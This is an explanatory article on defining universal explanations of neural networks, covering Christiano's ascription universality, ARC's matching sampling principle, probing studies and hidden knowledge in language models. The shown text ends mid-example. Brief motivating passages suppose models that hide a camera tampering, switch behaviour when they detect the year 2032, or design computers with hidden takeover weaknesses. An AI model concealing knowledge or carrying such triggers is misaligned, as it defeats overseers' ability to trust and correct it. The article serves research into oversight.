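# Defining universal explanations of what a neural network computes

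## What is a universal explanation of a neural network?

A universal explanation of a neural network is one from which a person could recover all of the network's knowledge and computation, on every input it could receive. Most explanations of neural networks cover only a single answer, or one kind of behaviour on selected inputs. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, want universal explanations because without them the people who supervise a system may miss the part of its computation that matters.

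Researchers have no accepted definition of a universal explanation of a neural network, but they have made two main attempts at one. Paul Christiano made the earlier attempt in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano founded, set out the later one in *Competing with sampling* (2025).

### Networks, averages and samples

A neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for the label "dog". It can be written as M_θ(x), where M is the architecture and θ is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determines which function the network computes. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples are good, and an explanation then treats the weights as fixed. The network has layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between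 its input and output. In the simplest networks, each activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, plus a constant, passed through a simple function such as max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero.

Take a network that reads 100 bits and whose only activation, h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), is its output. The weights on the other 98 bits are zero. The output is 1 when the first two bits are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and anyone who knows this understands the network completely.

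A modern language model is the same general kind of object, with up to trillions of weights. Its developers can read every weight but still cannot repeat the analysis in the last paragraph. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes giving GPT-5.6 randomly generated mathematics problems. He can measure how often the model solves them, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing how it works.

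The expectation of a network's output, written 𝔼[M_θ(x)], is its average over all inputs, weighted by their probability. The variance is the average squared difference between the output and its expectation. If every bit in the small network is a fair coin toss, the expectation is 1/4 and the variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

There are two practical ways to get the 1/4. One is to deduce it from the weights. Only two bits matter, and two fair bits are both 1 a quarter of the time. The other is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each and average the results. Running it on every input is impractical because there are about 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs. For n random samples, the expected squared error of the average is the output's variance divided by n. The typical error here is therefore about 0.043 with 100 samples and 0.0043 with 10,000, so each additional decimal place requires a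 hundred times as many samples.

Sampling is hard to beat as a general method because it requires no knowledge of the network. ARC gives the example of a circuit that outputs 0 or 1. A rough calculation suggests an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference, since the typical error is then 0.005, but sampling doesn't show its cause. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" when it follows deductively from the network's structure, as the 1/4 did above, but concedes that it has no formal definition of the word.

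### One output, one behaviour, everything

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into "dog" and "not dog", and three of its activations matter. The activation c is 1 when the photograph contains a curve typical of a dog's ear. s is 1 when there is a yellow sticker in the corner. r is 1 when the photograph was taken indoors, and the network uses r to correct for the lighting before detecting the curve. The label is "dog" whenever c + s is at least 1.

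An explanation of one output covers a single input. For example, a network labelled a photograph "dog" because the photograph contained a particular curve. An explanation of a behaviour covers many inputs. Suppose someone tests the network on 10,000 photographs, none of which has a sticker, and finds that it returns "dog" exactly when the curve is present. The network is then given a photograph of a teapot with a yellow sticker, and it returns "dog" again. Both explanations are true of the photographs they cover, but neither could have been used to predict the teapot's label.

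A better account would state that the label is "dog" when the photograph has the curve or the sticker. This rule predicts the label of every possible photograph, but it is still not universal because it leaves out r. Someone who had only the rule could not tell that the network separates indoor from outdoor scenes, although its activations contain that information and the network uses it in finding the curve. An explanation can therefore fall short of being universal by missing some inputs, or by predicting every output but leaving out what the network computes along the way.

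Larger test sets help with missing inputs, up to a point. If 10,000 photographs drawn at random contain no sticker, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 photographs from the same source have one. But stickers may be common in photographs from another source. A change in the inputs can make rare failures much more likely, which is the central reason *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives for studying failures too rare for sampling to find. ARC's standard for mechanistic estimates is stricter than that of ordinary statistics. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), one should never assume that a low error on 100 random inputs means a low average error. Random samples are good evidence about averages, but ARC excludes this evidence so that an estimate has to rest on how the network works.

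Saying that a network "knows" a scene is indoors means that one can read this information off its computation, and there may be several ways to read it. Christiano told a reader of his post that he was not assuming any fact of the matter about which beliefs a system has. His definition considers all reasonable ways of ascribing beliefs to the system.

### Why an overseer would need it

An overseer is the person, team or system that judges what an AI system does. Problems arise when the overseer knows less than the AI system. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a standard example, in which developers train a model to predict camera footage in order to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict normal footage even though it internally represents the tampering. A fully correct explanation of how the model predicted that footage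 could still leave a guard unaware of the burglar. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers would find nothing wrong, however many tests they ran, if none of the tests contained any sign of that year.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not check unaided. *AI safety via debate* describes one such method, debate, in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In iterated amplification, another such method, a human answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI model. Developers train a new model to imitate the human working with those helpers, then repeat the process with the new model as the helper.

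The ideal end point of iterated amplification is called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". It is an imaginary tree of people in which each person can pass subquestions to others, who can do the same. *AI alignment 2018-2019 review* treats both debate and iterated amplification as attempts to approximate the answer that an exponentially large tree of deliberating humans would give. It also reports that many people doubt such a tree could do everything that matters, because they think some cognition needs a large context or a flash of intuition that people working on small pieces for a limited time could not reproduce.

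The same doubt led Christiano to universality. *Towards formalizing universality* begins by asking whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though humans can't understand it. If such reasoning exists, a trained network may contain it. Training selects a network because it predicts well, which is good reason to expect that its internal conclusions are often accurate, including those no human could follow, and that an overseer who ignored them would be ignoring evidence.

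### Two answers to one question

Christiano and ARC both try to state what would show that somebody, or some algorithm, has understood everything that a given network computes.

In Christiano's preliminary definition, the overseer holds the understanding of the computation. He treats the overseer's answers to questions as its beliefs and compares them with every set of beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to the computation. The overseer is "ascription universal" if, for every computation, an informed judge would always prefer to rely on the overseer's beliefs. Evan Hubinger, in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), restates the idea as a form of honesty in which a system's explicit beliefs contain as much information, relative to what we now know, as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. Neither version defines the explanation as a separate object that one could store or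 inspect.

ARC defines an explanation, written π, as a text in a formal language. An algorithm called an estimator takes π as input, and π may be as long and as unreadable as the network itself. ARC conjectures that, with a suitable π, a mechanistic estimator can be as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction for lay readers, values the agenda for trying to give interpretability a clear goal, where researchers had earlier spoken of aims such as the "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks".

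Both proposals limit the resources that can be used to understand a computation. Some limit is unavoidable, because for any fixed overseer there are computations with more sophisticated beliefs. So Christiano lets the overseer grow with the computation, and hopes it need be only slightly more powerful than the computation. ARC lets the explanation's length grow in proportion to the number of weights, and gives the estimator roughly as much time as sampling would take.

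Christiano's definition can in principle cover any belief that can be put into words, such as the belief that the camera is broken, but it relies on an informal notion of a "reasonable" ascription and on the standpoint of a particular judge. ARC's principle is much more formal, and "mechanistic" is its only informal term. However, it tests understanding through estimates of numerical averages, and it takes further argument to show that good estimates can reveal whether a network has registered a broken camera.

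### Other meanings of "universal"

Two established uses of "universal" are easy to confuse with this one. One comes from the theory of computation, where a universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program. But a computer can run a program without explaining it. Running the dog classifier, for example, reproduces its label for the teapot but doesn't give the reason for that label. Christiano borrows one feature of this idea. A universal Turing machine runs other machines with only a modest slowdown, and he wants an overseer to keep up with a computation using similarly modest extra computing resources.

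In interpretability research, "universality" usually means the hypothesis that different networks, trained separately on similar tasks, learn the same features, such as curve detectors. Researchers could confirm this hypothesis without having explained most of what any network computes. A single network could also have a universal explanation even if other networks learned different features, though shared features would presumably reduce the work of explaining each one.

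### How the idea developed

Christiano published his post in January 2019, along with several others on its applications, and Hubinger's note followed that year. On 21 August 2020, Adam Shimi published a long reading of the post, arguing that its main contribution was the question Christiano posed and that the definition was a partial answer.

ARC's work began with estimation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) recounts that Christiano and colleagues asked in 2022 whether there is a general framework for deductive estimates of probabilities. That question led ARC to search for "heuristic explanations", formal accounts of a network's structure that fall short of proof. The paper credits Neyman and colleagues (2025) with the broad conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match or exceed any other estimation procedure. ARC organised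 its research around the matching sampling principle during 2025, and the paper applies mechanistic estimation to simple networks with random weights.

Later in 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he says the programme depends on two claims. The first, which he considers very likely, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he gives this a less than even chance.

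## What must a definition of "everything the network knows" get right?

A definition of a universal explanation needs a rule for what counts as a network's knowledge. We usually find out what a person believes by asking, and *Towards formalizing universality* treats the overseer the same way. If the overseer answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), it counts as believing that there probably are. Christiano points out that this rule would miss the beliefs of a native Spanish speaker, or of anyone who answered dishonestly. The rule is good enough for an overseer, because people would build it to answer questions and would rely on the answers. But the computation under examination needs a different rule, because it may contain information that it would never report.

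### Reading beliefs off a computation

Christiano therefore lists several ascription procedures, which are rules that take any computation and return a set of beliefs to ascribe to it. The procedures don't have to be practical, since he uses them only to set the standard that an overseer must reach.

One procedure is to put questions to C in some encoding and either take its answers at face value or ask which beliefs about unseen facts would explain them. For example, if a navigation program sends every driver the long way round a river, we could infer that it believes the bridge is closed, even though nobody asked about the bridge.

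Another approach starts from what C seems to optimise. For example, we give a chess program a position, see which move it makes, assume it is trying to win, and work out what it would have to believe for the move to make sense. We might conclude that it believes Black wins in a certain line of play, or that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is a turn gained over the opponent).

We can also ask how C's output would change if a fact were different. Suppose C outputs 1 when given the number 113327, which is prime. If it would have output 0 had the number been composite, we can say that C "knows" the number is prime. A program that outputs 1 for every number fails this test, although its output for 113327 is correct. But 113327 could not have been composite, so it is unclear what we should imagine when applying the test. Christiano doubts whether anyone can make it precise. Running C on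 other numbers of similar size would show how reliable it is on average, which is slightly different from whether it knows that 113327 is prime.

Finally, we can apply any of these procedures to part of a computation, or to its behaviour under one condition. If a system answers questions differently in English and Spanish, we can ascribe two sets of beliefs to it. If part of a program arranges data in memory for quick retrieval, we can ascribe to that part beliefs about which data the program will need next. In the dog classifier described earlier, the activation that registers indoor scenes is a belief of this kind.

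These procedures can yield different beliefs. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we get beliefs about chess, but if we assume that it is trying to pass for a human player, we get beliefs about what humans would do. Christiano requires the overseer to match every set of beliefs that a reasonable procedure yields, because choosing only one set would leave some beliefs out. If the definition counted only English answers, for example, an overseer could satisfy it while missing everything that the Spanish answers reveal.

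The requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because an overseer can easily match silly ascriptions of belief. One reader of the post asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG believes one format is better. Christiano replied that we may ascribe any fixed beliefs we like to the adding program, including beliefs about which operations please God. We have no reason to expect those beliefs to be accurate, so an overseer loses nothing by ignoring them, and a computation is hard to match only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

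### When the procedure does the work

A program that prints whatever number it receives does no factorising, but an ascription procedure could factorise the printed number and ascribe the result to the program. The program would then count as knowing the factors of every number it receives. If the definition allowed such procedures, no overseer of the size Christiano has in mind could meet it, because an overseer only slightly more powerful than the copying program can't factorise large numbers.

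Christiano therefore says that a reasonable procedure must not do the "hard work" itself. He has no formal test for this and calls it the biggest source of informality in his definition. He relies on examples instead.

Researchers who look for information inside real networks have the same problem and have found a way to measure it. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts some property of the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on reads the labels from the network or learns to do the labelling itself. They used ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. They also gave their probes a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of 45 labels and had the same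 label wherever it appeared. ELMo had no information about these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them.

A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores "selectivity", which was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26 for the linear one. The larger probe could learn nearly any labelling, so its success on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

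Restricting researchers to simple probes risks the opposite error, which is missing something the network knows. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher looked. The network may represent it in a more complicated way. A definition of what a network knows has to allow procedures complicated enough to decode the network's own encoding, but exclude those so complicated that they could produce the answer without it. Selectivity helps researchers compare probes, but it doesn't determine how complicated a procedure can be.

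The problem is worse when a language model reads the activations, because it has knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied methods in which one language model, the verbaliser, describes the activations of another, the target. They trained a target with 8 billion parameters on biographies of fictional people, with invented countries, foods and games. They confirmed that the target had learned these facts, then asked verbalisers about its activations. Both methods they tested scored zero on all six attributes.

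In another version, the people had realistic names but shuffled attributes. The verbaliser's answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts the target had learned. Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement. They took a verbaliser that had learned about the invented people and gave it activations from a target that had not. A faithful description would have contained none of the facts, but the verbalisers answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and attribute. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from a short list of possible values, but the experiments still clearly show an ascription procedure supplying the beliefs it is meant to find.

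### What models know but don't say

These difficulties would matter little if questioning a model recovered everything it knew. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. They asked three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, each about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct answer if the model had never produced it, and used another language model to mark every answer as right or wrong.

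They then measured how well different scores rank the answers. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher score. Three scores are external, meaning that they use only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

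One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma, one of the three models, was by far the most likely to generate "BMW", and ranking answers by their probability of being generated put only three of the eight pairs in the right order. Asking the model to verify each answer ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples.

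K was higher with the internal score for every model and every type of question. On average it was 40% higher than with the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe could not have learned these facts from its training data, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions and excluded the test facts. But it might have learned what correct answers tend to look like. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that in experiments where models write their own answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer text did as well as probes or better. They did not run this check on the questions in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues compare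 answers to the same question, which controls for question difficulty but not for differences in wording between answers.

In their main experiment, Villuri and colleagues studied a simpler way for knowledge to stay hidden. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half did, and the model said "yes" every time. Given a random valid conclusion and a random invalid one, a linear probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" was also higher for the valid conclusion 89% of the time, but the model was so biased towards "yes" that this difference never changed its answer. Correcting the bias with a single number raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost vanished.

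Such a bias can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compare rankings, which don't change when every score shifts by the same amount. The two experiments suggest that how much of a model's knowledge stays hidden depends heavily on the task, and that the output probabilities already contain a good part of what is missing from its final answers.

Whether a model appears to know a fact also depends on how it is asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the text that the models produced. They say that a model encodes a fact if it can usually supply the fact when given the passage that originally preceded it. A model knows the fact if it can usually answer all four of their questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. The strongest models, such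 as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out some knowledge that seems available only inside a model.

These two ascription procedures are both reasonable, but they attribute different beliefs to the same model. An overseer that matched only what the model knows in the stricter sense would miss facts that the model could supply in another context. However, the passage might give the answer away, in which case the procedure would again be supplying the answer instead of the model. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding facts that a reader could guess from the passage.

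### Learned axioms

The overseer must find a belief inside a computation and also have a reason to trust that belief. Christiano works through four test cases, with HCH, the idealised tree of humans, as the overseer. In three of them, the computation C searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of past questions, and then runs f on new questions. HCH has reason to expect f's beliefs to be accurate because f was selected for answering the past questions correctly. Training a neural network is roughly this kind of search.

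In the easiest case, f makes deductions. For example, f might judge whether Bob is bluffing at poker using the rules of the game and a learned axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH, which can see the past questions, follows f's deductions to check how well the axiom accounts for the known answers. It then applies Bayes' theorem, under which a hypothesis gains credibility in proportion to how much better it predicted the evidence than its rivals did.

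As an invented example, suppose the axiom yields a prediction for each of 20 past hands with 80% confidence, and 16 of the predictions are right. Under the rival hypothesis that twitching means nothing, each prediction has a 50% chance of being right. The evidence is then 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴ / 0.5²⁰, or about 47, times as probable under the axiom as under the rival hypothesis. If HCH initially gave the axiom a 10% chance of being true, it should now give it about an 84% chance. HCH can then repeat f's deductions on a new hand and reach the same conclusion about Bob.

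This can go wrong if HCH misjudges how likely the axiom was to begin with. A useless axiom would get at least 16 of 20 hands right about 0.6% of the time, so if C had tried a thousand useless axioms, about six would have done this well by luck. HCH therefore has to allow for how many axioms C could have tried. Christiano also notes that f's deductions might use unfamiliar concepts, in which case HCH could not simply follow them.

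### A simulation with people in it

Suppose f answers questions by simulating physics. It sets up a situation, uses a model of the dynamics to predict what happens next, and reads the answer off the result. HCH can check the model as it checked the axioms, by computing how well the model accounts for past answers.

"Everything the network knows" is hard to define because beliefs about physics may contain other beliefs. Christiano imagines an atom-by-atom simulation of a room where Alice and Bob are sitting. We could ascribe many beliefs about Alice and Bob to this computation, but its variables are the positions of atoms, and none is labeled "Alice".

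HCH would need what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which links quantities inside a computation to facts we can state in ordinary terms. For example, the hypothesis might be that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice, and that a certain vibration in the air is Alice saying she is about to leave. HCH could test it by checking whether it explains further facts about the people in the room, or whether the simulated Alice obeys constraints we already know apply to people. Christiano hopes that finding a bridging hypothesis won't be much harder than finding the physical model. The model had to fit facts about the large-scale world, so it must already contain part of the correspondence.

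Two bridging hypotheses may fit all the past questions equally well. If Alice never hid her feelings in any of them, HCH can't tell whether it has found the pattern of atoms for her mood or only the one for her smile. The two hypotheses would give different answers the first time she smiled just to be polite.

It is also unclear whether the simulator knows anything about Alice's mood. The positions of her atoms determine her mood, but a number also determines its factors, and we decided that a program that prints a number doesn't know those factors. One difference is that a simulator that predicts Alice's next remark has to carry out the processes in her brain that lead to it, whereas the program that prints the number does none of the work of factorising. Christiano acknowledges the problem and assumes, for the sake of the example, that some reasonable procedure ascribes beliefs about Alice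 and Bob.

### A matrix of unfamiliar beliefs

People already understand deduction and simulation. Christiano's third case is meant to represent methods that work but that nobody would have thought of. In this case, f forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers, called a matrix. The rows and columns correspond to uncertain facts about the world, and each entry represents the average product of two of them. The facts f starts with constrain the entries. Among the matrices that satisfy these constraints, f chooses the one with the largest determinant, a number computed from all the entries, and reads its forecast from one corner.

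A simpler version than Christiano's has three variables: the stock market, factory orders and freight prices. Each is equally likely to be +1, meaning it rises, or −1, meaning it falls. The correlation between two of these variables is the average of their product. It is 1 if they always move together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. Suppose f knows that orders have a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other two variables, but doesn't know a, the correlation between the market and freight prices.

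| | Market | Orders | Freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1 | 0.5 | a |
| Orders | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Freight | a | 0.5 | 1 |

The determinant of this matrix is 1 + 2(0.5)(0.5)a − 0.5² − 0.5² − a², which simplifies to 0.5 + 0.5a − a². The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the variables may have a negative average square. This restricts a to values between −0.5 and 1. The determinant is zero at both ends of that range. Its slope is 0.5 − 2a, so it reaches its maximum, 0.5625, where a = 0.25. (Maximising the logarithm of the determinant, as Christiano's f does, gives the same result.)

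This small case shows why 0.25 is a sensible guess. A correlation of 0.5 means two of these variables move together 75% of the time. Suppose freight prices give no information about the market beyond what orders give. Then the market and freight prices move together when both agree or both disagree with orders, which has a probability of 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, and that corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. So if freight prices rise, f should forecast a 62.5% chance that the market will rise too.

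But an overseer might face a matrix with thousands of rows and no labels, and the matrix alone may not be enough to recover the labels. In our example, every entry stays the same if we swap the labels "market" and "freight", or if +1 means "falls" instead of "rises" for all three variables. To find the right bridging hypothesis, HCH has to look at how the rows respond to information about the world, such as which entries f changes when given the fact that freight prices have risen.

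HCH would then need a reason to trust the matrix. It can easily learn from the record that f makes good forecasts. But the bare claim that a complicated program forecasts well has a low prior probability, so a Bayesian has reason to look for a more probable explanation. The bridging hypothesis provides one, because with its labels in place, the constraints that f imposes are facts HCH already knew, such as the link between orders and the market.

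Christiano then compares two hypotheses that HCH could adopt. The first is that f respects known facts about the world and, separately, happens to make good forecasts. The second is that, among the matrices consistent with what we know, the real world tends to match those with larger determinants. The second hypothesis explains both why f respects the known facts and why its forecasts succeed. If it is simpler than the two separate claims, HCH will come to favour it and will also trust the other entries in the matrix, including those that no past question covered.

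Christiano wants HCH to learn to trust the matrix from its success, rather than depend on an argument like the one about freight prices and orders. Finding such an argument is a separate problem from finding f and might be much harder. A version that people could understand might be far longer than f, and some methods may have no such argument.

Christiano calls this discussion speculative and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning for it. One weakness is that the record tests only the forecasts. Two programs could forecast the market equally well even if one filled the rest of its matrix with nonsense. HCH would have to notice that the nonsense matrix fits known facts less well, which it could do only for entries it already knew something about. Christiano hopes that the hypothesis that the matrix is trustworthy will be the simpler one exactly when we would trust the matrix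 ourselves on reflection, but his argument does not guarantee this.

### A process that designs a new one

In the remaining case, f uses its reasoning to design a new reasoning process, g, and C switches to g with little or no testing. People do this when they write a program and trust it because they know why it should work. For instance, someone who builds an automated mathematician trusts its theorems because a proof checker verifies them, not because of its track record. HCH can't rely on g's past success because g may not have any.

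Christiano's solution is to base our trust in g on our trust in f and f's trust in g. If HCH already understands everything f believes, and f has good reasons to think g will work, then HCH knows those reasons too. It can use them, along with everything else f knows, when it examines g as a new computation. The same step works again if g designs a further process.

This step depends on f having reasons for choosing g. If f found g by trying many designs and keeping one that scored well, there may be no reasons to recover, and HCH must again judge an unfamiliar method by its record. The step also assumes that HCH's original way of understanding f still works once HCH has f's knowledge too. Christiano thinks it probably does, and he worries much more about opaque computations that simply work.

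### Does behaviour settle what a computation believes?

Another reader of Christiano's post objected that behaviour doesn't determine beliefs. The reader said that ascribing beliefs to a computation means deducing them from its outputs, and had argued in earlier work that this approach fails for preferences. In the reader's view, we can't generally deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even by looking for the simplest explanation, because the agent may be irrational in unknown ways. We would have to decide in advance how it was irrational, and that interpretation would then determine what it believed.

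Suppose a chess program moves its queen to a square where the opponent can capture it. The program might be selecting moves to win and have failed to detect the threat, or it might be selecting moves to lose and have detected it. Both accounts explain the move, and watching more games might not show which is correct if the program's goals could change from one game to the next.

Christiano's definition avoids this objection because it requires the overseer to match every reasonable set of beliefs, rather than a single correct one. The overseer has to know that the opponent can capture the queen, because one reasonable set of beliefs ascribed to the program includes this, but it doesn't have to decide whether the program noticed.

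Christiano gives a similar example in which an AI system designs a computer with a hidden weakness that an attacker could use to take it over. If the weakness would work, a universal overseer knows about it. The people in charge can then reject the design without settling what the system "really" intended.

The reply doesn't remove the problem entirely. Sometimes people want to know what a system is trying to do so they can predict its behaviour elsewhere, and then the difference between the two accounts of the chess program matters, because they predict different moves in the next game. The reply also depends on the word "reasonable". If we may assume any kind of irrationality, we can read almost any belief into almost any output. Most of these ascriptions would be inaccurate and so harmless. The dangerous ones would be accurate because someone had put the right answers into the interpretation,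 as with the program that prints numbers. Christiano therefore still needs a better account of when the interpretation, rather than the system, supplies the answers, but the objection doesn't show that he needs a unique set of beliefs.

### Does every good heuristic have an explanation?

Adam Shimi sympathised with Christiano's argument that an overseer must understand whatever makes a successful heuristic work, but he pointed out that it rests on the conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. Shimi believes the conjecture is true.

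We can test it on a rule for recognising primes. The rule takes an odd number n, divides 2 to the power n − 1 by n, and classifies n as prime if the remainder is 1. Every odd prime passes, and the only composite numbers below 1,000 that pass are 341, 561 and 645. A search through short programs could easily find this rule, and its record would give us good reason to trust it on 113327.

A theorem of Fermat's explains why odd primes pass the test. Explaining why so few composite numbers pass takes much more number theory. But an overseer could learn what the rule implies about a number without knowing any of this. It could check the rule against known primes, estimate how often it fails, apply it to 113327, and be as confident in the result as that record justifies. It would not know which larger composite numbers pass, but the rule does not contain that information either. So an overseer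 can learn everything a heuristic implies about the world without knowing why the heuristic works.

That agrees with Christiano's discussion of the matrix, where he doesn't expect every good method of reasoning to have a clean argument for it. So his programme doesn't need the strongest form of Shimi's conjecture, but it does need a bridging hypothesis wherever a computation's internal quantities carry information about the world, and the overseer must be able to find that hypothesis with reasonable effort. The definition of "simple enough" must also allow long explanations. If a network has memorised a thousand exceptions to a rule, any explanation of it must include them all, and some may be facts it learned from its training data.

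In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano separates these demands, and he is much more confident that good explanations exist than that they are easy to find. A counterexample to Shimi's conjecture would be hard to recognise. Suppose researchers study a network for years and cannot relate some of its activations to anything they can describe. Either the activations reflect no belief that one could reasonably ascribe to the network, in which case an overseer can ignore them, or they reflect one that everybody has missed. Researchers cannot tell which is true without a definition of a reasonable ascription.

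## When does an overseer know at least as much as a computation?

Suppose we have ascribed a set of beliefs to a computation and learned the overseer's beliefs by asking it questions. To decide whether the overseer knows at least as much as the computation, Christiano compares the two sets of beliefs directly in *Towards formalizing universality*. He says he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief. Counting the facts each has seen wouldn't work either, because both may have the same data and differ only in what they infer from it. He treats each set of beliefs as a table that gives an expected value for every quantity one could ask about. A yes-or-no question becomes a quantity that is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so its expected value is the probability of yes.

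### Why the overseer can't be more accurate about everything

No realistic overseer could estimate every quantity more accurately than the computation does, so this is too strict a test of whether the overseer knows at least as much. Suppose a fair die lands on 6, and one of two observers learns that the number is even. That observer's probability for 6 improves from 1/6 to 1/3, but the probability for 2 rises by the same amount and so becomes less accurate.

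Learning almost any true fact raises the probability that an observer gives to some false claim. Suppose the observer gives a true fact F a probability p, less than 1, and let Y be a false claim that is compatible with F. Learning F divides the probability of "F and Y" by p, which raises it, although "F and Y" is false. The only exception is a fact so informative that it rules out every false claim.

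Requiring an overseer to be at least as accurate as a computation also fails, because the computation can be right by luck. Take two short programs, one that always prints that there are infinitely many twin primes and one that always prints that there are finitely many. One of them is right with complete confidence, so an overseer that answers "probably" can't be as accurate. But we had no reason to trust that program, so nobody would call it well informed.

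### The dominance condition

Christiano therefore asks which beliefs a judge would trust before knowing the truth. Write 𝔼 for the judge's expectations, 𝔼₁ for the overseer's and 𝔼₂ for those ascribed to the computation. Then 𝔼₁ dominates 𝔼₂, from the judge's standpoint, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

X can be any quantity with fixed limits, such as whether a bridge is closed. Φ is information about the two tables of beliefs, such as that the overseer thinks the bridge is probably closed and the computation thinks it is probably open. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is what the judge expects X to be after learning Φ, and the right side is what the judge then expects the overseer's estimate of X to be. The judge may not know that estimate, so 𝔼₁[X] is also uncertain.

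If Φ includes the information that the overseer's estimate is about x, the right side is about x, so the judge must expect X to be about x too. The judge must still expect this after learning anything else about the computation's beliefs that the limits on Φ allow. The condition is demanding even though 𝔼₂ appears only inside Φ, because if the computation had useful information that the overseer lacked, some Φ would reveal it and change the judge's estimate of X.

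A judge who trusts the overseer in this way also expects it to be at least as accurate on average. If we measure error by the squared difference from the truth, then:

𝔼[(X − 𝔼₂[X])²] = 𝔼[(X − 𝔼₁[X])²] + 𝔼[(𝔼₁[X] − 𝔼₂[X])²]

Expanding the left side also produces a term containing the product of X − 𝔼₁[X] and 𝔼₁[X] − 𝔼₂[X]. This term averages to zero because 𝔼₁[X] is the expected value of X for a judge who knows both estimates. The computation's expected error is therefore the overseer's expected error plus a quantity that can't be negative.

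Dominance also depends on how a computation arrives at its beliefs. Christiano imagines two computations that produce identical tables, but one does a lot of work to estimate a result and the other has the result written into its code. The judge might trust the first computation's result and consider the second's a wild guess.

### A bit and two signals

In a small example, X is a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Signal s₁ matches X 70% of the time, signal s₂ matches it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The computation receives only s₁, so its estimate of X is 0.7 or 0.3. The judge knows how reliable the signals are but sees neither.

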